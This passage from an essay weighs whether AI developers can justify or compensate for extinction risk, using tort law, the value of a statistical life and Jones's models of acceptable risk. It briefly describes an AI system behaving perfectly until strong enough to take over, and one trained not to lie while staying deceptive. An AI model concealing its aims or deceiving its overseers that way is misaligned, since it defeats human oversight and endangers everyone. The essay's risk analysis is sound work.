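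Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would instead give it the main role. But in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI, he grants that liability handles catastrophic risks badly if they are unlikely to produce warning shots. A court would never have anything to punish if a system behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to take over. He also says that it would be unfair to make a leading company pay if its progress led rivals to hurry and become careless.

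Companies might also learn to prevent the warnings without removing the danger. For instance, a developer could train its system never to lie to patients without fixing whatever made it deceptive. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this is a real problem and proposes that punitive damages be highest for harms that are hard to prevent without also making a catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but to apply it a judge would need to know a good deal about why the system misbehaved.

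Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would not compensate the people at risk. Punitive damages usually go to the people who sue, so the patients in the drug trial might become billionaires while everyone else whose life the developer had risked got nothing. The scheme could make premise 3 false by frightening companies into building safer systems, but it would not affect premise 6.

### A price for everyone in advance

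A company could instead pay everyone before it launches. Economists have a standard measure for pricing small risks of death, called the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 for a one-in-100,000 chance of being killed, together they accept $10 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a value of around $10 million for a 40-year-old American.

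At that price, the company would owe each person $100,000 for a 1% risk, or $800 trillion for eight billion people. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the total is nearly seven years of world output. A 10% risk would cost ten times as much. But a one-in-a-million risk would cost only $10 per person, or $80 billion altogether, which the largest companies could afford. Premise 6 is therefore doubtful for tiny risks, although sending $10 to every person alive would be an enormous job.

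For larger risks the company could offer shares in its future profits instead of cash. The shares would be worthless if the launch killed everyone, but so would cash. Jeb's insurance pays out only if he is injured, whereas people could benefit from payment for a risk of extinction only if it never happened. Such payment may still be worth accepting, just as a patient may sensibly join a dangerous drug trial for money she can spend only if she survives.

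The figures are useful for testing a company's claims about its system's benefits. If the company thinks the system has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the benefits are worth less than $800 trillion, the launch fails an ordinary cost-benefit test even without considering deontological constraints. The figures are much less useful for deciding what the company may do to someone who refuses the money.

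The $10 million figure comes from averages across workers who chose their jobs. A woman who refuses $100,000 for a 1% chance of death is no more mistaken than someone who won't sell her house at the market price. A reviewer for Jotwell argues that the law should ask what people would accept to bear a risk, not what they would pay to avoid it, because people own their lives and anyone who wants to endanger them must meet their price. If the woman says no sum is enough, then on this view no payment would fully compensate her.

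A government can force someone to sell their house to make way for a railway, paying them what it is worth. But the owner can buy another house, and a public body decides whether the railway is needed. A company that sent everyone a cheque and then launched its AI system would be taking something irreplaceable on its own authority, and people who refused the cheque would face the same risk as those who accepted it.

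The price also depends on people's wealth. A farmer who lives on $2,000 a year might accept a 1% risk for $5,000, so a company that paid each person the least they would accept could compensate the people of a poor country for the risk very cheaply. Paying everyone a flat $100,000 would avoid that, but many poor people would gladly accept a sum that many rich people would find insulting.

Money can also fail to repair a wrong even when the sum is large enough. Hayenhjelm's *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* distinguishes compensation that expresses an apology from compensation that does not. A company can hardly apologise by sending a cheque before a launch, because it is about to do the thing it would be apologising for.

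### How much risk higher consumption could be worth

Superintelligence might compensate people for the risk by making the whole world richer. Jones asks how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for that wealth, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer.

Economists use a number called gamma to measure how quickly extra consumption adds less to wellbeing as a person gets richer. When gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing however rich she already is. When gamma is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when it is 3, each adds a quarter as much. In these last two cases, wellbeing has an upper limit. If gamma is 2 and an average American's life today scores 6, infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

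In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up for illustration. If gamma is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If gamma is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% total risk. If gamma is 1 but the yearly risk is 2%, the AI should never run.

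His other model treats AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows 2% a year and people can expect to live 100 years. The table gives the largest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting, depending on the benefits of AI if all goes well.

| What a successful AI provides | Gamma about 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
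| 10% growth, and lives of 200 years | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, and lives of 200 years | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 2 or 3, not even infinite wealth would justify a 10% risk, the lowest figure that Amodei gave. Part of the reason is that ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on wellbeing without any gamble. With a gamma of 2, infinite wealth would justify a one-in-seven risk if there were no ordinary growth, and ordinary growth halves the acceptable risk.

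The same curves show why multiplying $10 million by the risk is misleading. The next table gives the lifelong rise in yearly consumption that would compensate someone for an immediate chance of death. The figures are for an American who now consumes $40,000 a year and expects no other change.

| Chance of death | $10 million multiplied by the risk, over 40 years | Gamma 1 | Gamma 2 | Gamma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
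| 1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,600 | $2,700 |
| 5% | $12,500 | $14,900 | $18,500 | $25,900 |
| 10% | $25,000 | $37,900 | $80,000 | No sum is enough |
| 20% | $50,000 | $139,000 | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

At a 1% risk the methods agree, so $100,000 is a reasonable payment for an American willing to accept it. At 10% they give different answers, because each extra dollar benefits the person less while the value of the life at stake stays the same. If gamma is 3, someone could refuse every possible payment for a 10% risk without being irrational or greedy.

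These curves do not fit the poor, however. With a gamma of 2, the model gives a negative value to a life on less than about $5,700 a year, implying that the person would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly value their lives. Jones says poorer people would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards, which is probably true, but a company could not use his model to work out what it would owe the farmer.

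Longer lives change the results much more than money does. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the acceptable risk rises above 25% even when gamma is 3. In the model, extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they can be weighed directly against the chance of dying. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on medicine, and it means that a company whose system would mainly make people richer has a far weaker case for imposing the risk than one whose system would lengthen their lives.

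Giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if the benefit is consumption alone, but raises it if people also live longer. With very little discounting and a gamma of 2, infinite consumption alone justifies a risk of only 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a longer and more valuable future. If people also live to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. Much of that increase comes from adding up the wellbeing of a population that grows faster because fewer people die. The 91% figure concerns total wellbeing, and nobody would have to accept a 91% chance of her own death as a fair exchange for that total.

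Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he agrees that this could lower the acceptable risk. If they are right, part of the loss would also go uncompensated, because a company that paid every person a fair price for the risk to her own life would have paid nobody for the risk to humanity.
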